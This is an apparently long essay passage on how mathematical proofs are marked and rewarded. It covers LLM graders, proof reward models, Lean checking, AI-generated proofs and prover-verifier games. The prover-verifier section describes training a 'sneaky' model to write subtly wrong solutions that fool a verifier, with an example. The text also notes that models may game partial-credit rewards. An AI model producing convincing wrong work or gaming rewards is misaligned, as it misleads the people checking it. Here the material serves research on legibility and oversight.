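The set contains roughly equal numbers of proofs in each of the four categories, so guessing would score about 25%. o3 chose the right category most often, 54.0% of the time. Gemini Deep Think had the smallest average error, 18.4% of the scale, or about 1.3 marks. Even a perfect marker would have an error of 3.9%, because the experts could give any whole number of marks, while the models could give only four different marks.

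This scale has no marks between 1 and 6, so it sharply separates success from failure. Ana's proof would be hard to place on it. Luong and colleagues put human marks of 4 to 6 in the "almost" category, but a proof that never uses a condition the theorem needs has more than the minor errors that category allows.

The results look much better for another marker in the same paper. This marker uses Gemini 2.5 Pro and receives a reference solution and marking guidelines. Its average marks for 14 public models correlated with the experts' averages at 0.96 on easier problems and 0.93 on harder ones, where 1 is a perfect linear match. For 170 internal systems, the correlation was 0.87.

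Luong and colleagues attribute the contrast to the extra guidance and to averaging over 30 problems. If a marker's errors are random and typically about 2 marks, the error in an average of 30 is about 2/√30, or 0.4. The averages can therefore correlate highly even when the marks for single proofs are poor. A high correlation also doesn't rule out a uniform bias, since a marker who gave every proof exactly one mark too many would still have a correlation of 1. Luong and colleagues found that their marker sometimes overlooked high-level logical errors and marked down unconventional but correct proofs, and they recommend using it alongside human checks.

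### Training a reward model to give marks

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a language model to mark proofs, then used its marks as rewards for a model that writes them. Mathematical experts first scored a sample of machine-written proofs:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof with every step clearly justified.
- 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or omitted details.
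- 0 for a fatal logical error or a critical gap.

The marker's reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the expert's score and s′ is the marker's. This encourages the marker to choose the middle score when it is uncertain. Suppose the expert's score has a 40% chance of being 0, a 20% chance of being 0.5 and a 40% chance of being 1. Answering 0 or 1 earns 0.5 on average, while answering 0.5 earns 0.6. A score of 0.5 can therefore mean that the proof has a minor fault or that the marker is uncertain whether it is perfect or worthless.

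A marker can also give the right score while citing faults that don't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to check whether the faults named by the marker are real and justify its score, and added the result to the marker's reward. The average quality of the marker's analyses, as rated by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the marker's scores were no less accurate.

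In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced the experts entirely. The system examined each proof many times and gave it the lowest score backed by enough confirmed analyses. It gave a 1 only if no analysis had found a genuine fault. Shao and colleagues report that these labels matched expert judgement well.

The final model's results are good evidence that the marks track correctness. When experts judged that it had fully solved a contest problem, its proof had passed all 64 of the model's own checks. The experts credited it with five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, a university contest where the best human score was 90. When it did not fully solve a problem, it usually identified real faults in its own proof. But these results support the top mark much more than the value given to partly successful proofs, which researchers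 have set very differently.

In *QEDBENCH* (2026), 48 experts graded university-level proofs on a scale of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1. A third expert settled disagreements between the first two.

| Scheme | Minor fault | Failed proof with something of value |
|---|---|---|
| Luong and colleagues | 86% | 14% |
| Shao and colleagues | 50% | 0% |
| *QEDBENCH* | 90% (oversight in the exposition) | 25% |
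| IMC, chessboard problem | 90% | 20% (fractions only) |

The two scales' descriptions don't match exactly, but their scores differ enough to change which model ranks higher. A model that solves ten problems with a minor fault in each scores 86% on the scale of Luong and colleagues but 50% on that of Shao and colleagues. A model that solves seven perfectly and makes no progress on the other three scores 70% on both.

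A single prompt can be inconsistent about which marks make a proof correct. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) instructs a model to count a proof as correct at 6 or 7 marks and as incorrect at 5 or below, but the same prompt describes proofs in the 5 to 6 range as largely correct and valid overall. The instructions in *QED-Nano* (2026) call for "conservative partial credit" when a step is plausible but lacks justification, which leaves the marker to decide how much credit to give.

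*Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) groups the known solutions to each problem by approach and gives markers a separate rubric for each group. On 90 proofs that people had marked, the marks from a single run of one model, Nemotron, had a correlation of 0.563 with the human marks. Averaging five runs raised the correlation to 0.726, and combining different models raised it above 0.8. Two versions of Gemini still differed by 0.34 marks on average when using the same rubrics on the same proofs. The older version gave partial credit to work that the newer one scored at zero, but gave full marks less often. The human marks were closer to the newer version's.

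The best way to decide whether a proof passes may not be the best way to rank proofs. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that requiring a unanimous verdict made acceptances more reliable, while majority voting missed fewer good proofs and ranked proofs best. The best cheap open models matched leading models on pass/fail agreement at 1–10% of the cost.

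*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the newest study, again uses the 2025 USAMO problems, with new expert marks. Its system treats the possible marks as options and decides which to try next. Compared with ProofGrader, the previous best marker, it reduced the error by 14% and improved quadratic weighted kappa by 26.4%. Quadratic weighted kappa measures agreement, corrects for chance and penalizes a disagreement by the square of its size, so being 6 marks out counts 36 times as much as being 1 mark out.

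### Whether mathematicians agree without a scheme

In all these studies, the experts who set the reference marks followed written guidelines. Mathematicians who judge proofs without such guidelines agree less than one might expect, even about validity. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians whether an argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it.

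The researchers also showed the mathematicians who had accepted the argument a reason that others had given for rejecting it, and most kept to their verdict. Any who had simply missed a flaw should have changed their minds. The same reasoning applies to raters who see the verifier's verdict before choosing. Inglis and colleagues conclude that mathematicians today share no single standard of validity.

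That conclusion rests on one argument, which may have been unusually contentious. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, showed five arguments to 94 mathematicians. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, both of which they regarded as atypical, but agreed about typical proofs that used standard methods.

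In interviews for *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians judged identical arguments differently depending on whether a colleague or a student had supposedly written them. A reader may trust a colleague to know why an unexplained step is true but expect a student to show it. An Olympiad marking scheme removes much of this variation by stating in advance what a contestant must prove.

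Mathematicians disagree more about a proof's other virtues. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein (2014) gave 112 mathematicians a short proof from *Proofs from THE BOOK*, a collection of elegant proofs. The proof shows that if finitely many points don't all lie on one line, some line passes through exactly two of them. The participants rated how well each of 20 adjectives described the proof, and the researchers combined 16 of the ratings into four scores, for aesthetics, intricacy, precision and utility.

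All four scores varied widely. On aesthetics, 60.4% of participants rated the proof below the midpoint of the scale and 31.5% above it. The participants fell into three groups: 51 found the proof beautiful, precise, useful and simple, 25 found it useful but neither beautiful nor precise, and 36 gave it low scores on everything. Neither research area nor career stage reliably predicted the ratings.

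Ratings may exaggerate such disagreement, because one person's "moderately accurate" can be another's "very accurate". Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, instead had 38 mathematicians compare proofs of the same proposition, and found extremely high agreement about which explained more. So experts can agree on a virtue other than correctness, at least when they compare proofs of one result. Reward models learn from the same sort of comparison.

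### Distance to a proof, or a convention

If partial marks measure how far an attempt is from a full proof, they depend on who has to finish the proof. A contestant who has solved the chessboard problem for the case with fractions is nearly finished if they know Dirichlet's theorem, but has to discover the theorem if they have never heard of it. Continuation labels for single steps also depend on the solver.

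We can measure how far an attempt is from a complete proof once we specify who will try to finish it. An experimenter could give Ana's attempt to a hundred contestants and Ben's to another hundred, then count how many in each group complete the proof within an hour. Marks that followed these counts would reflect a real difference between the attempts, though contestants with different training might produce a different order.

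Examiners don't always try to measure how close an attempt came to a full proof, however. By tradition, the IMO gives no partial credit for unfinished attempts to solve a geometry problem with coordinates. Chen, who blogs as vEnhance, defends this with a story about two students. Alice sees that the calculation would be too long and abandons it, while Bob fills five pages before giving up. If Bob earned marks, coaches would have to train students to write out such set-ups whether or not they could finish them. Bob gets zero to avoid creating that incentive, so his score doesn't measure how far he got. Developers who train a language model on partial marks face the same problem, because the model may learn to earn them without getting better at finishing proofs.

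Some rankings don't depend on how many marks each step gets. If Cleo does everything Ana does and also proves the lower bound, any scheme that gives marks for each step puts her ahead. If an attempt could contain any combination of the scheme's four steps, there would be 16 kinds of attempt and 120 pairs of kinds. In 65 of these pairs, one attempt contains everything in the other and more. The order of the other 55 depends on the marks for each step. Real attempts have less freedom, because later steps build on earlier ones, so one attempt would contain the other in a larger share of pairs. But Ben's approach isn't among the 16, and comparing him with Ana requires a judgement that doesn't follow from the theorem. A computer proof checker couldn't rank them either, since it would reject both proofs.

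High agreement under a shared scheme is therefore good evidence that markers can recognize whether a proof contains a given step, which is a matter of fact, but not evidence of whether the step deserves 3 marks or 1. Markers could agree perfectly that Ana beats Ben 4 to 0 under one scheme and that Ben beats Ana 2 to 1 under the other. Conversely, some of the models' difficulty on the 1,000 proofs from IMO-Bench may come from not knowing what the examiners had decided to reward.

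A better test would have two panels independently write marking schemes for the same problem, then mark the same incomplete proofs. Both panels should rank nested pairs in the same order. If they also agreed on most pairs like Ana's and Ben's, that would suggest they were responding to something in the proofs, although mathematicians who grew up with the same contests might agree because they share the same habits.

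## Computer-checked proofs: what remains to judge once validity is certain

Examiners can disagree about how much a step in a proof has to explain and how many marks it deserves. Neither dispute arises when a program checks a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, because the program accepts the proof only if every step follows and nothing is missing. No other verifier makes so few mistakes about validity. Lean is therefore the strongest case for the view that reward scores measure quality, since developers can train a model on its results without asking raters. It is also useful for finding the limits of that view, because people who disagree about which of two accepted proofs is better can't be disagreeing about validity.

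### How Lean checks a proof

Every expression in Lean has a type. The number 3, for example, has the type "natural number" (a whole number from 0 upwards). Statements are types too, and a proof is an expression, known as a proof term, whose type is the statement it proves. This is a complete theorem with its proof:

`theorem two_add_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl`

The statement comes after the colon. The proof term, `rfl`, is short for reflexivity, the rule that everything equals itself. Lean computes 2 + 2, gets 4 on both sides and accepts the proof.

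Longer proofs are functions. A proof of "if A, then B" turns any proof of A into a proof of B, and a proof about all natural numbers takes a number n and returns a proof for that n. A proof uses an earlier theorem by giving it the inputs it needs. The checker confirms that each function receives inputs of the right type, much as a compiler rejects a program that tries to subtract a number from a name.

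A small part of Lean, the kernel, does this checking. Proof terms can be enormous, so people and language models usually write short commands called tactics, which Lean expands into a proof term. If a bug in a tactic produces a faulty term, the kernel rejects it, so nobody has to trust the tactics or the model that chose them. People still have to trust the kernel, but it is small enough that other programmers have written independent versions to cross-check it. They also have to accept the proof's axioms, the assumptions it doesn't prove. Lean lists these on request, which shows whether the author has skipped a step with the placeholder `sorry`.

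### What the kernel does not check

The kernel checks that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Functions in Lean must return a value for every input, and where ordinary mathematics leaves the value undefined, Lean's libraries usually pick a convenient one. Natural numbers can't be negative, so 3 − 5 is 0. Division by zero also gives 0. These conventions cause no contradictions, because the theorems about subtraction and division include the necessary conditions, but they can mislead anyone who translates a statement carelessly.

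| Ordinary mathematics | Careless version in Lean |
|---|---|
| 3 − 5 + 5 = 3 | With natural numbers, 3 − 5 + 5 = 5 |
| Only 1 and −1 equal their own reciprocals | 0 does too, because 1/0 = 0 |
| 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit | With natural-number division, every term after the first rounds down to 0, so the sum is 1 |

A careless author could therefore prove that the series in the last row has a finite sum. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, but the proof would be worthless as a result about the series. Contradictory assumptions are another problem, because any conclusion follows from them.

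Such mistakes have been common even in statements that researchers use as a standard test. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh compared the formal and informal versions of the problems in miniF2F, a widely used set of competition problems, and found discrepancies in more than half. They also had models translate each problem into Lean and then prove it. The best combination of models succeeded on about 36% of the problems, whereas the published accuracies of 97% for translation and 69% for proving would suggest about 67%. The discrepancies explain a considerable part of the shortfall. Some of them are simplifications rather than errors, so the share of statements that were plainly wrong must be lower than the share with discrepancies.

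The written proof can also differ from the Lean proof. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 2026) presented an AI-generated proof, both as a paper and in Lean, that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. Hansen's *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) argues that the two versions do not correspond, and that checking a translation may therefore give no confidence in the original text. It also proves that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder, in general, than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns all possible texts, so it doesn't show how often translations go wrong in practice.

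The effect of a mismatch depends on where it is. If the formal statement is wrong, the Lean proof doesn't prove the intended theorem. If the statement is right but the Lean proof takes a different route from the paper, the theorem is proved and only the paper's argument is in doubt. Readers then need the paper only to understand why the theorem is true.

Lean leaves people much less to check. Someone still has to read the statement and its definitions, which may run to a few pages, but Lean's kernel can check thousands of lines of proof.

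### Valid proofs that experts could not read

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 shows this division of labour. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of conditions, each of the form "this or this or this", can all hold at once. With n yes-or-no variables, there are 2^n combinations to try. The hypothesis, which dates from 1999, is that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) time.

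In *The Exponential Time Refutation*, a post on the blog *Computational Complexity*, Lance Fortnow (2026) writes that the algorithm OpenAI's model found runs in time 2^(n · g(n)), apart from a minor factor, where g(n) is at most a constant times log log n / √(log n). As n grows, g(n) falls towards zero, so it eventually drops below any positive constant c.

The expression falls very slowly. With base-2 logarithms and no constant, it is 1 when n = 2^16, 1/2 when n = 2^256, and 1/16 when n = 2^65,536. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's own settings that its best algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such an input. The hypothesis is still false, because it is a claim about what happens as n grows without limit.

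Szeider also read the Lean statement. It correctly expresses the intended result, but with a weaker bound than the paper's main theorem. The weaker bound still refutes the hypothesis, though it took a person who knew the field to confirm that.

Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported another a month after the first. A verifier that only checks validity would rank all these proofs equal, but Fortnow advises readers who want to understand the result to start with O'Donnell's. The proofs don't quite prove the same theorem, though, because O'Donnell and Kintali gave up the best bounds for simplicity.

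OpenAI's other results that month posed the same problem on a much larger scale. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, counts 372 results released on 6 October, all from one internal model that spent about three hours on each problem. Only some came with Lean proofs. A sign error, the kind of mistake a kernel catches, led to the retraction of one result, on the Hodge conjecture. But a day after the release, when Aaronson wrote, almost no human understood any of the proofs.

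One of them proves the Unique Games Conjecture and came with a Lean proof. The conjecture says that when some assignment satisfies 99% of a large system of simple equations, finding one that satisfies even 1% is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as 3-SAT. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. On first reading, she called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". It cited earlier work without explaining why the work applied, and it scattered the properties of one key component throughout the text, so she had GPT-6 Astra collect them.

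Some three weeks later, after studying the proof with several leading experts and the same model, Moshkovitz was giving lectures on it. The kernel's result had not changed, but she could now explain the new idea, a particular way of encoding data, and where it fitted into the argument. She had also identified parts of the proof that might be useful elsewhere, including a probability bound based on a trick with harmonic numbers.

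In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow describes checking a proof without understanding it. As a new graduate student in 1985, he spent many hours on a handwritten manuscript of a famous lemma until he felt he had checked every step, which is roughly what a proof assistant's kernel does. When his advisor, Michael Sipser, asked for the intuition, he had none, and the checking had not helped him explain the result. He understood the lemma only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of it.

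People have complained about OpenAI's writing, but Fortnow points out that human papers are often hard to read too, especially in early versions, and he gave up on fully understanding some celebrated ones. He also quotes a colleague's view that bad writing forces the reader to work out the details. If so, readers might sometimes learn the most from the least legible proof, but Fortnow doesn't accept this as an excuse for bad writing.

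Experts readily separate whether a proof is correct from whether they understand it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses an AI-generated proof that goes beyond a theorem he proved in 2016. He presumes it is correct because there is reportedly a Lean version, but says he will need time to digest it. When Anthropic's model found the crucial idea for a faster algorithm for 3SUM, a classic problem about numbers that add up to zero, the company paid two researchers to write up a digested version before anyone announced the result.

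### Training models to shorten proofs

Some of the length of formal proofs is unavoidable. Fortnow, in *Complexity and Lean* (2026), takes a textbook argument that works only if n^k / 2^n is less than 1. For k = 3, this fails for n from 2 to 9. On paper, nobody mentions such short inputs, but a Lean proof has to handle them separately. It also has to prove that a computer can carry out some trivial operations quickly. Fortnow thought this too obvious to mention when he first presented the argument, but formalizing it is very laborious.

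Training can make proofs even longer. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) attribute language models' convoluted Lean proofs to a reward that depends only on correctness. Such a reward does not discourage unnecessary steps. One machine-written proof of a 2025 IMO problem has 4,357 lines and is 16 times as long as the informal version.

To fix this, Gu and colleagues also reward brevity. A small language model reads a valid proof and writes a new one. If Lean accepts the new proof and it is no longer than the original, the reward is the fraction of the original's length that the model removed. Cutting a proof from 1,000 tokens to 400 therefore earns 0.6. An invalid proof earns 0, even if it is only 50 tokens long. To shorten a proof as far as possible, they generate many candidates, keep the shortest valid one, and start again from that.

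On 194 machine-written proofs from miniF2F, the average length fell from 334 tokens to 75. On 75 proofs of Putnam competition problems, it fell from 1,468 to 811. The average reduction per proof was larger than these figures suggest, at 87.9% and 57.2%, because short proofs shrank proportionally more than long ones. Four proofs from the 2025 IMO lost between 44% and 54% of their length. A model trained on shortened proofs also scored about 2% better on miniF2F than one trained on the originals.

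Like validity, a proof's length can be checked without a rater, but someone had to choose length as the measure of quality. Most of the shortened proofs also ran faster, but several ran much slower, usually because the model had replaced an efficient method with a short command to try every case. Gu and colleagues then repeated the procedure with computing effort as the measure. The slow proofs disappeared, and the new proofs were slightly longer.

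Neither measure is the same as clarity. Suppose the theorem is that n² + n is even for every whole number n from 0 to 1,000. A very short proof can have Lean check all 1,001 cases. A slightly longer one uses the fact that n² + n = n(n + 1) and that one of two consecutive numbers must be even. The second proof explains the result and shows that the limit of 1,000 is unnecessary, but a reward for brevity could favor the first. Gu and colleagues hope that shorter proofs will be easier for people to understand, but their experiments measure length, speed and usefulness for training, not readers' understanding.

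### What proofs are for

Thurston (1994) argues in *On proof and progress in mathematics* that mathematicians succeed if they enable people to understand mathematics and think about it more clearly. His example is the four-colour theorem, under which four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a massive computer calculation, and the proof caused a long controversy. Thurston thinks that few people really doubted the result, and that the controversy arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true and couldn't learn this from the calculation.

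He also describes how valid theorems seem to have held a subject back. Early in his career he rapidly proved major results about foliations, a topic in geometry, and wrote them up in a style that assumed a great deal of background. Within a couple of years, other mathematicians were leaving the field, although plenty of interesting questions remained. Thurston blames both the difficulty of his papers and newcomers' sense that there was little credit left to earn. This is one man's account of one field, so it can't show how much each cause contributed. He was also not a neutral party. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that he wrote the essay after Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticized speculative mathematics and used his work as an example.

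*What is good mathematics?* (Tao, 2007) lists 21 qualities, of which rigour is one, and concludes that even these are not enough, because the quality of a piece of mathematics also depends on how it builds on earlier achievements or leads to new ones. By 2026, proofs had become plentiful. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) summarizes a lecture in which Tao divided what follows the initial problem-solving into five stages: generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it, publishing it, and making it part of what later generations learn. AI is already strong at generating proofs and improving quickly at verifying them, but Tao holds that the other three stages still need people.

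The opposing view is that validity is the only standard every mathematician must accept, and everything else is taste. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* (1994), Jaffe and Quinn complain that Thurston had drawn attention away from what they consider the main issues, reliability and proof in the written record. According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), Tao's own list treats every quality except rigour as somewhat subjective, which gives this view some support. Mathematicians do disagree about the other qualities, as they did when Inglis and Aberdein asked 112 of them to describe one short proof.

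Validity cannot be traded off against a proof's other virtues, because an ugly valid proof still establishes its theorem and an elegant proof with a false step does not. Earlier researchers had shown that many optimization problems are NP-hard to solve even approximately if the Unique Games Conjecture is true. A valid proof of the conjecture made all those results theorems, even before anyone understood the proof. *The meaning of doing mathematics* (2025) therefore goes too far in calling true statements that nobody understands "useless".

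Everyone must accept that a computer-checked theorem follows from the listed axioms, but they can still reject an axiom. Lean's standard library, for example, relies on an axiom of choice, which some mathematicians reject because it asserts that objects exist without saying how to construct them. Thurston goes further and calls the usual foundations of mathematics "polite fictions", though few of the people who work with them seem troubled by this.

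The larger weakness is that "taste" covers very different things. A proof's beauty may well be a matter of taste, but how long the proof takes to check is not, and neither is whether a given group of readers can rebuild the argument after studying it. As with redundant steps, the answer depends on the readers. When Thurston presented one of his proofs at a workshop in 1980, some parts took two minutes to explain to topologists and an hour to explain to analysts, while other parts were the reverse. So there may be no single ranking of proofs by clarity that holds for all readers.

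Tao's wider test, whether a result leads to more good mathematics, also depends on what happens. A reward model that gave higher scores to proofs that later work will build on would be estimating something real. But Tao warns that this is hard to predict without hindsight, so no program could confirm the score when a developer needs it.

Readers still have to weigh these qualities against each other. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis gives the sharper bound, so a researcher who needs the bound for another theorem will want that one. O'Donnell's is easier to learn from, and a lecturer preparing a class will probably want it.

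## Training for correct answers and the clarity of solutions

A proof can pass Lean's check and still be too hard for a specialist to follow, because a reward for validity does not directly reward clear writing. But muddled reasoning is more likely to go wrong, so a model trained to reach correct answers might also learn to set out its steps in an orderly way. A verifier's score would then reflect more of a solution's quality than it seems to. Experiments since 2024 suggest that training for correctness improves clarity on some tasks but not on others.

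### Right answers that people struggled to check

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested how training for correct answers affects the clarity of solutions to grade-school word problems. They lightly trained a model from the GPT-4 family on mathematics written by people, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct.

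The researchers then had 75 people judge solutions from different stages of training. Each person had 45 seconds per solution, without a calculator or scratch paper, and saw equal numbers of right and wrong ones. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly trained model's solutions as on less optimized ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most.

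The time limit probably accounts for some of this. Solving a problem twice is a sensible precaution that a patient reader might welcome, but someone with 45 seconds has to get through both methods. Solutions were also labeled by their final answers, so a reader who rejected a right answer because of bad reasoning was apparently counted as mistaken.

Results on other tasks are more mixed. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a small model on 40 kinds of puzzle, again rewarding only the answer. To test whether its reasoning was sufficient by itself, they deleted the answer and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. The reasoning passed if GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer both times, which is a lenient test because both answers can be wrong.

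Sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks. It reliably rose only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. In geometry, for example, the model learned to write out slopes and the equations of lines. On puzzles about rearranging a matrix, its accuracy improved while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. Yu and colleagues suspect that the model could do many of the puzzles without written reasoning, so the reward had little influence on what it wrote. When they trained it to answer directly, it did about as well or better on the tasks where its reasoning had been least informative.

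Training only for correct answers seems to produce clear solutions mainly when a model has to write down its steps to get the answer right. Even then, the steps only have to be usable by the model, and the unintelligible solutions to word problems show that a person may not be able to use them.

### A game with a small verifier

Kirchner and colleagues tried to keep solutions legible by training the large model, which they call the prover, against a much smaller one. Each round has two phases:

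1. They train the small model, the verifier, to give right solutions higher scores than wrong ones.
2. They train the prover in two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns rewards for right solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

The prover's new solutions then join the verifier's training data, so a trick that worked in one round is less likely to work in the next. Both models restart from their original state each round.

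The verifier is an ordinary reward model, fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula, except that its labels come from reference answers and not from raters. Suppose it gives four solutions to a problem the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, which average 0.5. The most successful version of the prover's reward would work like this:

| Solution | Verifier's score | Relative to the average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
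|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 2 | +1.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Right | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Right | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

The solution in the third row is correct, but it gets the same penalty as the incorrect one below it because the verifier scores it as less convincing than average. A helpful prover therefore has to produce solutions that are correct and that a small model can easily recognize as correct.

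The sneaky solutions became subtler over the rounds. In a problem from the third round, two flatmates need paint for 1,150 square feet, and they split the bill. A gallon covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The prover's only mistake is to write that 1,150/400 is 3.25, which it rounds up to 4 gallons, giving a cost of $100 each. The correct figure is 2.875, so they need 3 gallons and owe $75 each.

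People checked the helpful solutions faster and more accurately as training went on. By the end, they did as well as they had on the original model's solutions, although the prover was now far more accurate. The prover achieved about half the gain in accuracy that training for correctness alone had produced, and Kirchner and colleagues call the missing half a "legibility tax".

The method's success depended on the size of the verifier. It worked when the verifier had used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in training. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and one solution to a question about a man's age ended with the statement that he had paid 385 dollars. With a verifier as large as the prover, accuracy was high but legibility was poor. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that the method would have worked in both cases with better settings.

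This experiment gives some support to the view that reward scores measure quality. The verifier learned only from right and wrong answers, with no labels for clarity or human preference, yet training against its scores produced solutions that people could check more reliably. The likely reason is that a small model can identify a correct solution only if the steps are simple enough for it to process.

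### Whether the tax is worth paying

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracies in the OpenAI study at about 60% for the legible prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness. Suppose that a reader misjudges 15% of the legible prover's solutions and 30% of the other model's. These error rates are invented, but they match the finding that errors nearly doubled. Out of 100 solutions from each model, the reader would do the following:

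| | Correctness only | Trained against a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions written | 80 | 60 |
| Right solutions accepted | 56 | 51 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 6 | 6 |
| Right solutions rejected | 24 | 9 |

The reader accepts the same number of wrong solutions from both models, but more correct ones from the model whose solutions are harder to follow. Someone who wants as many correct answers as possible might therefore prefer that model. The legible model might be better for finding out which problems a model gets wrong, because 34 of the 43 solutions that the reader rejects from it are wrong, compared with 14 of 38 from the other model.

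*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained with rewards for correct answers and for following a fixed layout. The model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

For the next model, R1, the developers added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. If the target is English and 180 of 200 words are English, the reward is 0.9. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, language mixing increased as training continued without the reward but stayed under control with it. Accuracy with the reward was about the same in mathematics and slightly lower in coding. The developers accepted this loss, saying that the reward "aligns with human preferences" and makes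 the output more readable.

In a similar experiment, *Think Natively* (2025) removed a language-consistency reward from the training of a small multilingual model. Accuracy went up, but the model answered every question in English, whatever language the user had written in. A program that compares only final answers would score this as an improvement, even though users who can't read English couldn't follow the solutions.

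### Rewriting a finished solution

In the OpenAI study, the same text served as both the prover's working and the reader's explanation. Kirchner and colleagues suggested that this might be why training for legibility reduced accuracy so much. They proposed leaving the working alone and having a second model rewrite it for the reader. Kim and Lee tried this in February 2026.

They first trained a solver, based on Llama-2-7b-chat, to solve word problems, rewarding only correct answers. Then they froze it and trained a faithful translator to turn each solution into one that a small verifier could check, while keeping the solver's answer. A sneaky translator produced convincing solutions with wrong answers, as in the original game. When the solver's answer was wrong, the faithful translator lost reward for making the solution unusually convincing.

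| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so adding the translator reduced the number of correct answers by about one over the whole test. The ordinary game did much worse here than in the OpenAI study. Kim and Lee note that their version didn't let the prover reason before writing its solution, which could also explain the gap.

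The researchers observed that the rewritten solutions became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator needed longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. The experiment shows that rewriting need not reduce accuracy, but not how much it improves legibility, because the researchers did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

Yu and colleagues avoided the legibility tax in a different way. They rewarded sufficient reasoning as well as right answers, and the model's reasoning improved while its accuracy matched that of ordinary training. The tax may therefore result from particular training methods rather than being an unavoidable consequence of correctness.

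A rewritten solution doesn't record how the solver found the answer, so anyone monitoring the solver for bad reasoning needs the original working. A student who wants to know why the answer is right has little need for it, because a good explanation doesn't have to include false starts.

### How much a weaker model can use

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, studied that original working on a much larger scale. They collected 84,396 traces, the notes that a reasoning model writes before its final answer, from 12 open models. The problems came from MATH, GPQA (graduate-level science) and the LSAT (logic puzzles for law-school applicants).

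Their measure, transfer utility, is how accurately a weaker model finishes a problem after seeing only part of a trace. The weaker models were Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B. Suppose two 12-sentence traces both reach the right answer, and a weaker model continues each from four different points.

| Sentences shown | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | Transfer utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A | Wrong | Right | Right | Right | 75% |
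| Trace B | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 25% |

Trace A is more useful because the weaker model can take over halfway through. But a trace that opens with "the answer is 5" could score 100% without explaining anything. Roytburg and colleagues therefore call the average in the table first-order transfer utility and add a second-order measure. For a set of traces, they record the point at which the weaker model first gets the right answer, and calculate how evenly those points are spread. With four possible points, an even spread gives 100%, a fifty-fifty split between two points gives 50%, and a set in which the first success always comes at the same point gives 0%. (The formula is the entropy of the distribution divided by its maximum.)

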